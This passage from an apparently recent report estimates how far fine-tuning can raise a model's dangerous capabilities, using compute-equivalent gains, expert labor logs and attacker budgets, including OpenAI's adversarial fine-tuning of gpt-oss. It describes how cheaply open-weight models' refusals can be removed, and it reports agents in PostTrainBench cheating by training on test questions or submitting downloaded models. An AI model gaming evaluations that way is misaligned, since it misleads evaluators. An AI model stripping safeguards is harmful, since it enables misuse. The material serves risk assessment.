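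Snell and colleagues then used this relation to predict where stronger models would begin to succeed without any fine-tuning. They fine-tuned only the 3-billion-parameter models, on data subsets of varying size, and extrapolated down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt. On MMLU and GSM8K, the method worked for models trained with about 4 times as much compute as the strongest model used for the fit. On two other language tests, it worked for models trained with about twice as much.

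They also tried a harder case, a set of programming problems called APPS. Even the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 solved only 0.16 percent of them with prompts alone. The method predicted a starting point of around 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. No LLaMA 2 model of that size exists to check the prediction.

A developer can use this when a model scores no better than chance on a dangerous task. If a few hundred examples raise the score, the model is probably close to the scale at which the ability appears, and a successor with a few times the compute might show it without fine-tuning. CEG is of little use while the score is at chance, because more training compute doesn't change the score until the loss falls to E, so the log-linear slope is zero.

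Snell and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning exposes an existing ability or speeds up the learning of a new one, which is the distinction between elicitation and teaching from the section on examples. They also warn that fine-tuning may help less on agent tasks that combine many skills.

### The best scores people have reached

Another way to estimate what post-training can add is to look at what thousands of developers have achieved. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected scores for about 7,000 models released between 2022 and 2026. For each level of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that 98 percent of the post-trained models stay below. They call this the capability boundary, and an S-shaped curve fits it well:

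boundary(z) = y₀ + H × σ(a + bz), where z = log₁₀ C and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Here y₀ is the lowest level of the boundary, H is the height of its rise, and a and b set where the rise happens and how steep it is. A sigmoid levels off at the top, so it avoids the most extreme predictions of the log-linear fit. At 10²⁴ FLOPs, the boundary is 83 percent on an instruction-following test, 56 percent on MMLU-Pro and 54 percent on the hardest level of MATH.

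On four of the six tests, a boundary fitted to one period also held for the next, with errors of no more than about 2 percentage points in the share of models below it. Mathematics was the main exception. In a separate fit that allows for release dates, the boundary for a 13-billion-parameter model rises from 3 to 94 percent on the MATH problems between the start and end of the data, and from 15 to 52 percent on MMLU-Pro. A margin set from the early mathematics scores would have been badly wrong within a few years, although newer base models as well as better post-training contributed to the rise.

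The room for improvement also differed by task. Plain pretrained models were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro and other knowledge tests, but far below it on mathematics and instruction following. Dangerous tasks often mix both kinds of task, so fine-tuning might add little to a model's recall of facts about pathogens but much more to its ability to reason through a failed experiment.

The boundary resembles S(B), the best score within a budget, except that nobody recorded the budget. Zhang and colleagues know how much compute went into each base model but not how much work went into improving it afterwards. They acknowledge that an underrepresented recipe could put the true boundary higher, and presumably few developers were trying to maximize a dangerous skill. About 2 percent of models exceed the boundary by construction, and a capable attacker's model may well be among them.

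### What reasoning training added

The largest recent enhancement is reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to make models work through a problem at length before answering. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated its CEG by fitting a sigmoid to earlier OpenAI models and finding where o1, the first reasoning model, fell on the curve. On PhD-level science questions, o1 did about as well as GPT-4o would have done with 9 times the pretraining compute. Across several tests and pairs of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the central estimate of the CEG was about 10, with a range from 1 to 100. The reasoning models probably used less than 20 percent more training compute than their predecessors.

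Epoch AI compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking and attributed roughly half of the gain to reasoning training and half to the thinking, which made the model's outputs 10 to 20 times as long. Each half amounts to a factor of about 3. The comparison assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is essentially its predecessor plus reasoning training, which Anthropic hasn't confirmed. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI checked showed practically no improvement. The gains were largest where a computer can check the answer, as it can in mathematics but not in most dangerous laboratory work.

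An open-weight model released in early 2024 would have passed its tests before anyone outside the laboratories knew how to do this. That is the main reason to leave a margin for techniques that don't exist yet.

### Setting a safety margin

CEG can put a number on such a margin. Suppose a developer expects later enhancements to add at most a factor of 10 in equivalent training compute on a dangerous task, beyond today's best methods. The released model should then never outperform a model from the same family that has 10 times the training compute and uses today's methods. If the developer has such a model and it stays below the worrying score T after serious elicitation, the released model has a margin of about 10.

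A developer that tests a raw pretrained model needs a much wider margin for future gains than one that tests a competently fine-tuned model. METR (2024), an organization that evaluates AI models, tested agents built on GPT-4 on 195 tasks. OpenAI's own post-training raised the success rate by 26 percentage points, from about 5 to about 30 percent, a gain comparable to the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. METR then added better tools and prompts, along with a model that chose among eight possible actions at each step, but these raised the rate by only another 8 points, which was not statistically significant. However, METR could only fine-tune through OpenAI's interface and expected that considerable room for improvement remained.

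Marking a compute margin on a curve also requires converting it to points. A CEG of 10 is worth 5 points if scores on the task rise by 5 points for every tenfold increase in compute, but 20 points if they rise by 20. In the second case, a model scoring 10 points below T isn't safe.

An earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy used a similar idea. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the policy, the company planned a new comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) or six months of post-training enhancements. At Lifland, Becker and Campos's estimated rate, six months of enhancements would be equivalent to about a threefold increase in compute, with a range of 2 to 6, which would make the two triggers similar in size. Anthropic has since revised the policy several times, and Anthropic (2026) describes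 version 3.1.

### Where no equivalent compute exists

CEG is most misleading when general training would never produce the improvement. The released gpt-oss model scored zero on long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. A larger model with the same refusals would also score zero, so no value of C′ would match the fine-tuned model's score. Similarly, more training on text filtered to remove dangerous biology wouldn't give the *Deep Ignorance* models the facts they lack, but fine-tuning on documents containing those facts might. In both cases the CEG is infinite or undefined, however long the fine-tuning took.

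Tools cause the same difficulty. Davidson and colleagues describe a system that connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment and synthesized several substances. A language model without equipment can't do this at any scale, so they give no CEG for the system. Similarly, Lifland and colleagues say that GPT-4 with internet access would probably beat even GPT-6 without it on tasks that require acting online.

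Averages can also mislead when the skill is narrow. An enhancement that gives a 50-fold gain on one dangerous task and none on 20 harmless ones would look negligible in an average, but an attacker who cares only about the dangerous task would get the full 50-fold gain. A developer making an inability argument about such a skill should therefore set the margin in raw scores on tests of that skill, and use CEG only as a rough check on the margin's size. Anthropic's 2023 policy, which Davidson and colleagues cite as an example of a safety buffer, set its margin in raw scores. It counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10 percent of its attempts, and treated the danger threshold as reached once the model passed half of the tasks.

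## How much of elicitation is expert labor, and can it be measured?

Davidson and colleagues list the compute each enhancement required beside its gain, but not what people were paid to develop it. They name technical labor as a cost but leave it out because compute is easy to calculate and relevant to some governance questions. Those are fair reasons, but a reader who sees only the compute figures could easily conclude that some of these results cost almost nothing.

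### Where the hours go

Expert hours are the skilled human time that goes into elicitation. Experts write or collect the training data and choose the learning rate, the number of passes and the other settings. For reinforcement learning, they also build training environments, which consist of the tasks, the simulated systems where the model attempts them, and the programs that score the results. When the score stays low, they read what the model wrote and work out why.

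Diagnosing poor performance can take longer than one might expect. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a team gave AI agents the research questions of two unpublished papers to work on, then spent over a hundred hours analyzing the agents' logs to understand why the results were poor.

METR's March 2024 guidelines make diagnosing failures the core of elicitation. Evaluators run the model on practice tasks and sort its failures. Some are spurious, such as a refusal or a bug that cuts off the instructions, and evaluators should fix all of these. Some are real, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, and more work may or may not fix them. Others are tradeoffs, where an easy fix for one task would hurt performance on others. The team can stop once it has dealt with every major type of failure, or with the five most important causes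 if new ones keep appearing.

The evaluators then run a separate set of test tasks, read every run that fell short of the best possible score, and describe what went wrong. METR's own study of GPT-4 agents, for example, had 195 tasks, some of which the team ran three times, for a total of 249 runs. At the best agent's success rate of 38 percent, about 150 runs would need an explanation. If each took 15 minutes to read and explain, that would be nearly 40 hours of work for a single version of the agent.

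Some of those hours don't require an expert. By METR's definition, an attentive person with no special knowledge of the subject can recognize and correct a spurious failure in the model's behavior. But deciding whether a model has misunderstood a technical concept takes someone who understands the concept. METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way and described its recommendations as informed guesses. The stopping rule depends on the failures that remain, so two teams could follow it correctly and spend very different amounts of time.

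Training software automatically records steps, losses and GPU time, but not the afternoon a researcher spends working out that the training data was badly formatted. Researchers often divide their days between several projects, and few have a reason to keep timesheets for a paper. By the time they publish, they may not be able to reconstruct the hours.

### 800,000 labels and $340 of compute

One result in the survey by Davidson and colleagues appears to need very few FLOPs but took a great deal of human work. It concerns verifiers like the one that chose among 100 mathematics solutions. A verifier usually learns from whether each practice solution reached the right final answer, which a computer can check. But some solutions reach the right answer by luck despite bad reasoning, and the verifier learns to score those highly too. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues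 instead had people judge each step of the reasoning and trained the verifier to predict their judgments. This method, called process supervision, produced much more reliable verifiers.

The people supplied 800,000 step labels. Davidson and colleagues assume about 50 tokens per step and two passes through the data, which makes 80 million tokens. They put GPT-4's original training at roughly 10 trillion tokens, so the share is 0.0008 percent, or about 0.001 percent. For the gain, they use a smaller model trained with about 200 times less compute. Process supervision raised its score by about 8 percentage points, while moving to the larger model raised it by 20, so

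CEG = 200^(8/20) ≈ 8

The cost and the gain therefore come from models of very different sizes, and the gain at GPT-4's scale could be larger or smaller.

If GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs to train, as Davidson and colleagues assume, fine-tuning the verifier took about 1.6 × 10²⁰. That costs about $340 at the H100 speed and price used earlier. Even at 5 seconds per label, the labeling would take 4 million seconds, or about 1,100 hours, rather than the thousands of hours Davidson and colleagues give. The real total may well have been in the thousands, though, because 5 seconds isn't long to check a step in a mathematical argument.

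| Time per label | Total hours | Cost at $20 an hour | Cost at $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 1,100 | $22,000 | $111,000 |
| 30 seconds | 6,700 | $133,000 | $667,000 |
| 2 minutes | 26,700 | $533,000 | $2.7 million |

Even the lowest labor cost in the table is about 65 times the cost of the fine-tuning.

The labels could still have cost less than more pretraining. By the same estimates, training the smaller model took about 10²³ FLOPs, or $210,000, and using eight times as much compute would have cost about $1.5 million more. At $100 an hour, the labels would have cost less than that if each took no more than about a minute.

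Lightman and colleagues also saved labor by using active learning, which selects the solutions where a human judgment would be most valuable. They then released the whole dataset so that the cost of collecting it would no longer keep other researchers out. Anyone training a similar verifier on mathematics can now start with 800,000 labels without doing any labeling. On an axis of expert hours, the release moved this result far to the left, even though the model did not change.

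### A year of work on GPT-4 agents

METR's 2024 study of post-training enhancements measured what a team's work added to a model. The team built four versions of a program that lets a language model act as an agent, and these roughly followed the team's progress over the previous year. The simplest could only run commands and Python code. The second used OpenAI's own format for messages and tools, and the third added web browsing, file editing, vision and tools for structured reasoning. The last added a model that chooses among eight actions, which METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings. At a minute per rating, the ratings alone would have taken about 150 hours.

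The success rates were 5 percent for the raw GPT-4 model, 30 percent after OpenAI's post-training and 38 percent with METR's additions. These rates are hard to plot against labor because the hours are mostly unknown. METR spent only a day or two improving the prompts for the raw model, and thinks better results were likely possible. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much work went into the post-training. METR's additions took "nontrivial effort" over about a year, but METR doesn't give the hours or the number of people.

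A low return on labor may also occur because the model had little capability left to elicit, or because the team spent its time on the wrong techniques. METR says it left out many obvious techniques, such as fine-tuning the model on human demonstrations of the tasks. Two publicly available agent programs did noticeably worse than METR's simplest agent with the same underlying model, so somebody who spent a day installing one of them would have gotten a worse result than with the simplest agent.

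### Whose hour, and which hours

An hour of one person's work can be worth many hours of another's. A specialist who has fine-tuned dozens of models might see in ten minutes that the learning rate is too high, while a newcomer could lose a week to the same problem. Weighting hours by wage corrects for this only partly, because pay also depends on location, employer and demand. A biologist who earns less than a programmer may be the only person on the team who can write a correct answer. A claim that a model withstood "100 expert hours" therefore needs to include a description of the experts.

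One way to calibrate a team would be to time it on a model whose hidden ability is already known. METR recommends trying the evaluation procedure on a reference model first, and suggests password-locked models as another check. Recording how long the evaluators took to recover the hidden ability would also give a rough measure of their speed. If a team needs 40 hours to unlock a model that other teams unlock in 4, its failure after 100 hours on a new model gives little reassurance that the model lacks the capability. The locks are artificial, though, and removing them quickly doesn't show that a team can write good training data in virology.

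Failed attempts create a bigger gap in the count. They are left out of compute figures too, but a discarded training run at least leaves a bill, while there is no record of an idea that somebody considered for two days and dropped.

Knowledge also carries over from one model to another. METR developed most of its techniques on GPT-4 and then largely reused them on GPT-3.5. It points out that GPT-3.5 might have scored higher with the same amount of dedicated work, in which case the comparison overstates the gap between the two models. The hours spent on GPT-3.5 would also be misleadingly low, because they would leave out the work of developing those techniques on GPT-4.

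If F is the number of hours a team needs to develop its methods and m is the number it needs to apply them to one model, then

average hours per model = F/n + m

for n models. With F = 300 and m = 20, the first model takes 320 hours and the tenth takes 20, with an average of 50. All ten models could be equally hard to elicit. A developer who reports only the 20 hours makes the tenth model look much easier to modify than the first, and one who reports 320 overstates the work for anybody who already has the methods. Both F and m belong in the report.

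### Tools that replace specialists

Once someone has packaged a method as software, F falls to almost nothing for everyone else. Removing the safeguards of an open-weight model used to take time and deep expertise. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a 2026 NPR report on WXXI News, describes tools that do this in a few minutes on an ordinary computer. People can also download copies that someone else has already altered, which takes no fine-tuning.

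These tools only remove refusals and don't teach a model anything new. Someone who removes a refusal in minutes might still need months of specialist help to improve the model's laboratory advice. A single axis of expert hours hides this difference unless the evaluator draws separate curves for willingness and skill.

Software can also choose the settings, which replaces judgment with computing time. A person who runs TamperBench's automatic search doesn't need to know which learning rate is likely to work. A specialist might have found a good setting in three attempts instead of 40, so the automated search would appear as more effort on a plot against FLOPs, even though it takes fewer expert hours.

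Something similar has happened to the step labels used in process supervision. *PRO-Step* (2026) used labels written by an AI model, QwQ-32B, to train a verifier for a system that answers questions by searching documents. The researchers checked 50 worked solutions themselves and agreed with 84 percent of the model's judgments. They also compared its labels with those of a stronger AI model, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.82 on final answers but only 0.12 on intermediate reasoning steps. Those steps made up just a tenth of the sample, but they would probably matter more in a task such as troubleshooting an experiment.

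According to *FreePRM* (2025), automated labeling generally takes substantial computing power and can produce unreliable labels that make the verifier worse. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) notes that human labels remain useful as a standard for testing automated ones and as seed material for larger datasets. Automated labeling therefore still involves some human work, but far less per label.

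### Agents that fine-tune other models

AI agents can now carry out a whole fine-tuning project. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a small pretrained model, a test to improve its score on, internet access and ten hours on one H100. They got no starter code, training data or suggested settings, and nobody helped them during the run.

In one example of an agent replacing expert labor, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve the programming score of a model with 4 billion parameters. It found a public dataset and began training on about 203,000 examples, but the run timed out after almost six hours. It then cut the data to 20,000 examples, fixed a missing file, and trained once more on 30,000 examples in the time left. The model's score rose from 0 to 37 percent. The agent cost $4.62, and the GPU at most about $30. The agent's log includes the failed training run and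 its exact duration, which a person might have left out of their report.

No human time went into the run itself, but people had already put work into the public dataset. The results were also well short of what professionals achieve. Across four models and seven tests, the best agent reached a weighted average of 23.2 percent, compared with 7.5 percent for the untrained models and 51.1 percent for the developers' own post-trained versions. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt gave 18.1 percent, so much of the agents' gain may have come from teaching the models what kind of answer the tests require.

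The agents did much better on some narrow tasks. One trained a model to call software functions with 89 percent accuracy, compared with 67 percent for the version Google had post-trained as a general assistant. The comparison is a little unfair to Google, which wasn't optimizing for that one test, but it is still relevant because an attacker wouldn't be trying to build a general assistant either.

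Scores have risen quickly since. In November 2026, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reported 36.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the four models, against 44.8 percent for the official version and 4.5 percent for the untrained one. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore closed about 79 percent of the gap between the untrained and official versions. The best agent in March closed 36 percent, but that figure is an average over all four models.

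Some agents in the March study cheated by training on the test questions or submitting a finished model they had downloaded. Rank and colleagues used another AI model to catch this. In a test for dangerous capabilities, such cheating could make a harmless model look dangerous, so part of the labor saved on training goes into checking the agents' work.

### How many hours an agent saves

AI companies have begun to measure how much research labor agents can replace. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without human help, 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of jobs monitoring training runs but only 35 percent of jobs launching them. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют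 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news article about the findings, reports a 29 percent success rate for building training and evaluation environments. It also relays OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved, so better models may not explain the whole rise.

A success rate has to be converted before it can go on an axis of expert hours. Let h be the time a person would need for a task, p the chance that the agent succeeds, and v the time a person spends checking its work. If a person redoes every failed task from the beginning,

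human hours per task = v + (1 − p) × h

Suppose a task takes an expert three hours and checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour. With the success rates above, the average expert time for monitoring a training run falls from 3 hours to about 1.1, but for building an environment it falls only to about 2.6. At $100 an hour, an agent is worth up to $187 per attempt at monitoring but only about $37 per attempt at building an environment. These figures are rough because the success rates cover tasks of different lengths and a failed attempt may still leave something useful. Still, agents so far seem to have automated supervising runs much more than building the tasks those runs depend on.

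Checking can also take a lot of human time. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished may contain mistakes that need a lot of human correction. If checking took an hour instead of half an hour in the example, building environments with an agent would take more human time than building them without one.

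Still, much of the work that used to take expert hours is now paid for as AI usage. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI per day in October at list prices, which would pay for 24 hours of work at $100 an hour. Researchers were also asked what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30 percent of its compute. The question was hypothetical, but the answers are among the few available estimates of how people, agents and compute trade off in this kind of work.

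OpenAI also counts agent-workdays, each eight hours of an agent's running time. By mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 of them for every human workday, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work*. Agent-workdays would be a poor replacement for expert hours, because an agent might do a month of human work in eight hours or spend all eight on an idea that a specialist would have rejected at once.

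That kind of judgment has been harder to get by spending money on AI. In the experiment by AI as Normal Technology, the agents had six days and thousands of dollars for computing and AI use. They proposed directions that impressed the expert reviewers, then dropped them based on poor data. When their own reviews identified problems, they added caveats and carried on. Both runs ended with more than half of the AI budget unspent. The papers' original authors rejected both results, but they knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Elicitation usually has a clearer goal than open-ended research, because a test score shows whether the last change helped. For many dangerous skills, however, someone first has to devise a good test.

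By contrast, Nathan Lambert (2026) argued in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* that complete post-training at the frontier is becoming less accessible because it needs so many resources. He also sees large gaps in the published literature. This trend is compatible with the rapid automation of narrow fine-tuning, because a person who wants one skill from a released model doesn't need a complete frontier recipe. But where published methods don't cover that skill, the person needs either an expert or many attempts.

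The expert hours needed to elicit a capability can fall after a model's release even though the model stays the same. A developer who finds that a dangerous skill takes 200 hours to elicit today shouldn't assume it will still take 200 hours next year. It would be safer to work out which of those hours an agent or a packaged tool could replace, price those in dollars, and count the rest separately as human time.

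### What a labor log should record

A useful log can be simple. The invented example below is for a team fine-tuning a model to answer questions about tax law.

| Days | Work | Who | Hours | AI and compute | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Adapted tools from an earlier project | Engineer | 12 | $20 | 18% |
| 3–7 | Wrote 60 worked answers | Tax specialist | 30 | $0 | 18% |
| 8–10 | Trained on the answers, then abandoned the approach | Engineer | 16 | $400 | 21% |
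| 11–12 | Read 80 wrong answers | Tax specialist | 14 | $0 | 21% |
| 13 | Checked longer answers written by an AI agent | Tax specialist | 8 | $150 | 21% |
| 14 | Trained on the longer answers | Engineer | 2 | $30 | 46% |

The project took 82 hours and $600. Someone with the finished data and settings could repeat the last run in 2 hours for $30. The tax specialist worked 52 of the hours, so a team with an excellent engineer but no tax specialist would probably have failed. A training log would show only two sets of runs and a sudden jump in the score.

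The log should describe each person's relevant experience and what the team started with. If the tools from the earlier project took 150 hours to build, the team should record that in a note beside the first row. If the team bought data from a labeling company, it should record the number of labels, the time each took and the labelers' qualifications. For AI agents, the log should include the model, the date, the price and the human time spent on instructions and checking.

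People should fill in the log daily or weekly during the project, because they're likely to forget or underestimate dead ends afterwards. Each entry should also include the best score so far, so that an evaluator can plot the same project's scores against specialist hours, total hours or dollars.

Readers can't tell from a log whether the team used its time well. In its guidelines, METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and recommends that another team try to beat it. If the other team keeps a log too, readers can see what it achieved and how many more hours it needed.

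## Which axis matches the budgets of people who might misuse the model?

A labor log records the effort of the evaluator's team, but an inability argument depends on how much effort an attacker could make. The most useful axis for that argument is the resource the attacker would run out of first. For an attacker who has few good examples, a curve plotted against compute extends far beyond what they could achieve.

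### The input that runs out first

The quantity S(B) from the first section, the best score within a budget, had only one budget. A real attacker has several at once: data, compute, money, skill and time. Let bⱼ be the amount of input j that the attacker has, and costⱼ(r) the amount that recipe r uses. Then

S(b) = the highest score of any recipe r with costⱼ(r) ≤ bⱼ for every input j

An input binds if more of it would let the attacker reach a higher score. Which input binds depends on whether the inputs can replace one another.

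Suppose first that they can't, and that each unit of elicitation work needs a fixed amount qⱼ of every input. The attacker can then do

work = the smallest of b₁/q₁, b₂/q₂, b₃/q₃, …

In a hypothetical case, one unit of work takes 10 good examples, 2 hours of engineering and $5 of compute. An attacker with 50 examples, 40 hours and $10,000 has enough examples for 5 units, enough hours for 20 and enough money for 2,000. The examples run out after 5 units, when the attacker has spent only $25 on compute, so another $10,000 would not let them do any more work.

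At the other extreme, every input has a price and money can buy a substitute for any of them. The minimum then becomes a sum:

work = (total value of everything the attacker has) ÷ (cost of one unit of work)

More of anything helps, and dollars are the natural axis.

Most real cases are somewhere in between, and they can shift as AI improves. If an AI model learns to write usable examples for $1 each, the invented attacker, with the same resources as before, can do 20 units of work before the engineering hours run out. If an AI agent can then replace the engineer for $50 an hour, the attacker can do about 105 units before the money runs out. The Effective Altruism Forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* makes this argument about real safeguards, saying that once a capable agent can do the engineering, resisting tampering is largely a matter of making it expensive.

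Fine-tuning is also only part of what an attacker has to do. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses a gate to represent the point at which a harm becomes feasible for a given actor, and a ladder to represent the resources needed to reach it. Each actor already has some of these resources, such as money, staff, materials or a laboratory, and AI may supply some of the others. The same model's usefulness can therefore range from almost none to decisive, depending on what the actor already has.

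Developers don't always say which attacker they have in mind. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes that they describe the attacker before they run the tests, much as medical researchers register a trial's analysis in advance. The description has six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the subject, organizational capacity, operational infrastructure, financial capacity and time horizon. Financial capacity corresponds directly to a dollar axis, and technical sophistication and subject knowledge correspond roughly to two kinds of expert hours. Organizational capacity has no obvious axis, although it probably matters a good deal to a group of 30 people.

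### Five actors

The table gives a best guess for five kinds of actor. The last is a company with no bad intentions whose product could still reach people who would misuse it.

| Actor | What probably runs out first | Most useful axis | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice using published tools | Subject knowledge and practical skill | Novice hours with the best published copy | One laboratory trial; good evidence on the cost of removing refusals |
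| Skilled individual | Good training data, then time | Examples, with a note of who wrote them | Known compute costs; the rest is inference |
| Funded group | Specialists willing to help | Specialist hours | Mostly conjecture |
| State | Perhaps nothing in fine-tuning; perhaps time | Months saved over the alternatives | Conjecture |
| Company with a specialized model | Nothing, since it stops at its business goal | Tokens of training in the field | Documented in kind, not in amount |

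A novice can remove a model's refusals for very little money. The refusal-removing tools in the WXXI News report can run on a laptop costing about $400. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, listed over 6,000 models altered by one such method, compared with about 600 in 2024. Adam Hadley, who runs the nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism, reports in CTC Sentinel (2026) that a model with 70 billion parameters had a refusal rate of only about 1 percent after fine-tuning that cost under $200 and needed a single GPU. In Hadley's own pilot test, two publicly available models without safeguards complied with 89 and 100 percent of harmful requests.

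Some evidence suggests that practical skill is what novices lack. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* describes a trial in which 153 people with little biology experience attempted laboratory tasks relevant to producing a virus. Four people with AI models completed the core tasks, compared with five in a control group with only the internet. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, and CSIS notes that the trial used models from mid-2025. In another study that CSIS cites, nonexperts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with people with only the internet. AI seems to have helped much more with writing protocols than with laboratory work.

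However, a developer can't set the novice's budget at what a novice could train. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that one modified copy can reach many users. The novice's budget therefore includes the work of the most capable person willing to publish a modified model. Many people publish models that don't refuse. It is harder to guess whether anyone would publish one trained for weapons work, because that would attract far more attention.

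A skilled individual can fine-tune a small model without help, and compute is unlikely to stop them, since the whole *Deep Ignorance* run cost about $26. Tse and colleagues argue that the risk from the largest open-weight models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, because serving and fine-tuning those models takes a lot of compute and expertise. Their argument applies more to full fine-tuning than to adapters. Full fine-tuning of a trillion-parameter model, at 16 bytes per parameter, needs at least 200 H100s, which cost $600 an hour at $3 each. Training adapters, at 2 bytes per parameter, needs at least 25 H100s, or $75 an hour. A determined person could pay that for a few days, but would also have to know how to run training across several machines.

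That leaves data and time. O'Brien and colleagues expected good training data to be harder to get than compute, but nobody seems to have measured how many good examples one person could collect in a dangerous subject. That number must vary a lot. A programmer could gather hacking exercises from public competitions, but a programmer without a biology background couldn't tell which laboratory answers were correct.

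A funded group can buy most of what an individual lacks. With $1 million, it can rent 1,000 H100s for about two weeks at $3 an hour each, or pay for 10,000 hours of work at $100 an hour. But specialists who would knowingly help with a weapon are presumably scarce at any wage, so the group may run out of willing specialists before it runs out of money. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss gives this some indirect support. Wallace and colleagues had the resources of one of the world's best-equipped laboratories, but the first limitation they list is the size and diversity of their training data, which took careful work by domain experts.

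Money figures for groups like this may also be incomplete. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the decision to release open weights, notes that published cost comparisons for hacking tests cover only the use of the model and leave out procuring the compute, paying the operators and gaining access to a target.

An elicitation curve may be the wrong tool for a state. An attacker with far greater resources could train or repurpose a separate model, as *Gradient Immunity* (2026) acknowledges when it limits its defense to low-budget attackers. States may also have their own scientists, laboratories and industrial capacity. The question is then how much time the released model saves a state over its alternatives, and *Who Does Withholding Delay?* recommends listing those alternatives separately for each group of attackers. Even extensive testing may not settle this question. According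 to Zhang, in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

Unlike the others, the company isn't trying to elicit anything dangerous. Wallace and colleagues mention that dangerous skill could be a by-product of fine-tuning for general science or cybersecurity. Tse and colleagues add that training on harmless, commonly used data can accidentally erode a model's safeguards. A drug company may have excellent data, specialist staff and a large computing budget, so none of the limits on an attacker apply, and it stops training when the product works.

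The risk may be greatest with small scientific models. According to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), specialized biology models are usually open-weight and easier to train, share and modify than large language models. AISI found that filtering the training data of protein models was effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning. A company that fine-tunes such a model for legitimate work might restore the missing ability without noticing. Since the company has plenty of other resources, the amount of training it does in the field, in tokens or FLOPs, is probably the best guide to how much of the ability it will restore. There is little published evidence on how many tokens this would take.

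### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

The gpt-oss study, which Wallace and colleagues published on August 5, 2025, is the most detailed public attempt to simulate one of these actors. Its simulated adversary has strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning and a seven-figure compute budget, so it resembles the funded group.

Wallace and colleagues trained a near-final version of the larger gpt-oss model (about 120 billion parameters) with the same software OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. After they lightly adjusted the settings, refusals fell to nearly zero and general abilities didn't suffer.

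In the biology arm, the team trained the model to search the web while it reasoned. The training data combined public and internal question sets with material made for the project. In early experiments, the model was furthest from human experts at debugging protocols (finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure), so the team generated extra data for that skill.

The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3, the closed OpenAI model used for comparison, on a test of tacit knowledge, but lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. The two were about equal on average across four tests run with SecureBio, an outside biosecurity nonprofit. The fine-tuned model did well on written questions but stayed below the expert baseline at debugging protocols, even with the extra data. On one of these tests, the baseline was 54 percent, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

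Its lead over other open-weight models was small. It was about level with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 on one protocol test. On long-form questions about threats, it was within the margin of error of all three other open-weight models. It was clearly ahead only on a new troubleshooting test, where the original gpt-oss also led. On SecureBio's tests, it beat DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access by about 3 to 5 points.

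In the cybersecurity arm, the team trained the model on competition challenges with a command line and web access, and blocked sites that contained the solutions. The model scored below o3 on every test. Removing refusals could not help, because the original model had never refused these tasks. Web access hardly helped, because the model didn't try to browse in 74 percent of cases and browsing found something useful in only 4 percent. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and giving up on promising approaches. The team also tried supervised fine-tuning and having the model choose among several possible actions, but neither added more than four percentage points.

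The number of attempts needed can limit one attacker but not another. From the scores with repeated attempts, Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional-level ones. Somebody searching public source code for flaws on a private computer could make that many tries, but somebody attacking a live network would risk detection with each one. The second attacker is limited by how many attempts can go unnoticed, which none of the usual axes measures.

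### Is the result an upper bound?

Any fine-tuning run gives only a lower bound on S(b), although the study's title calls its estimate worst-case. The result can be treated as an upper bound only if the people being modeled would do no better than the evaluators, and several choices in the study affect how believable that is.

One problem is that the plot of progress in biology counts training steps, while the adversary has a budget in dollars. The plot doesn't number the steps and the paper doesn't give the compute that the run used, so a reader can't tell whether the curve ends at $10,000 or at $1 million. If the run cost much less than the adversary could afford, the result bounds what an attacker with less money than the one in the threat model could do.

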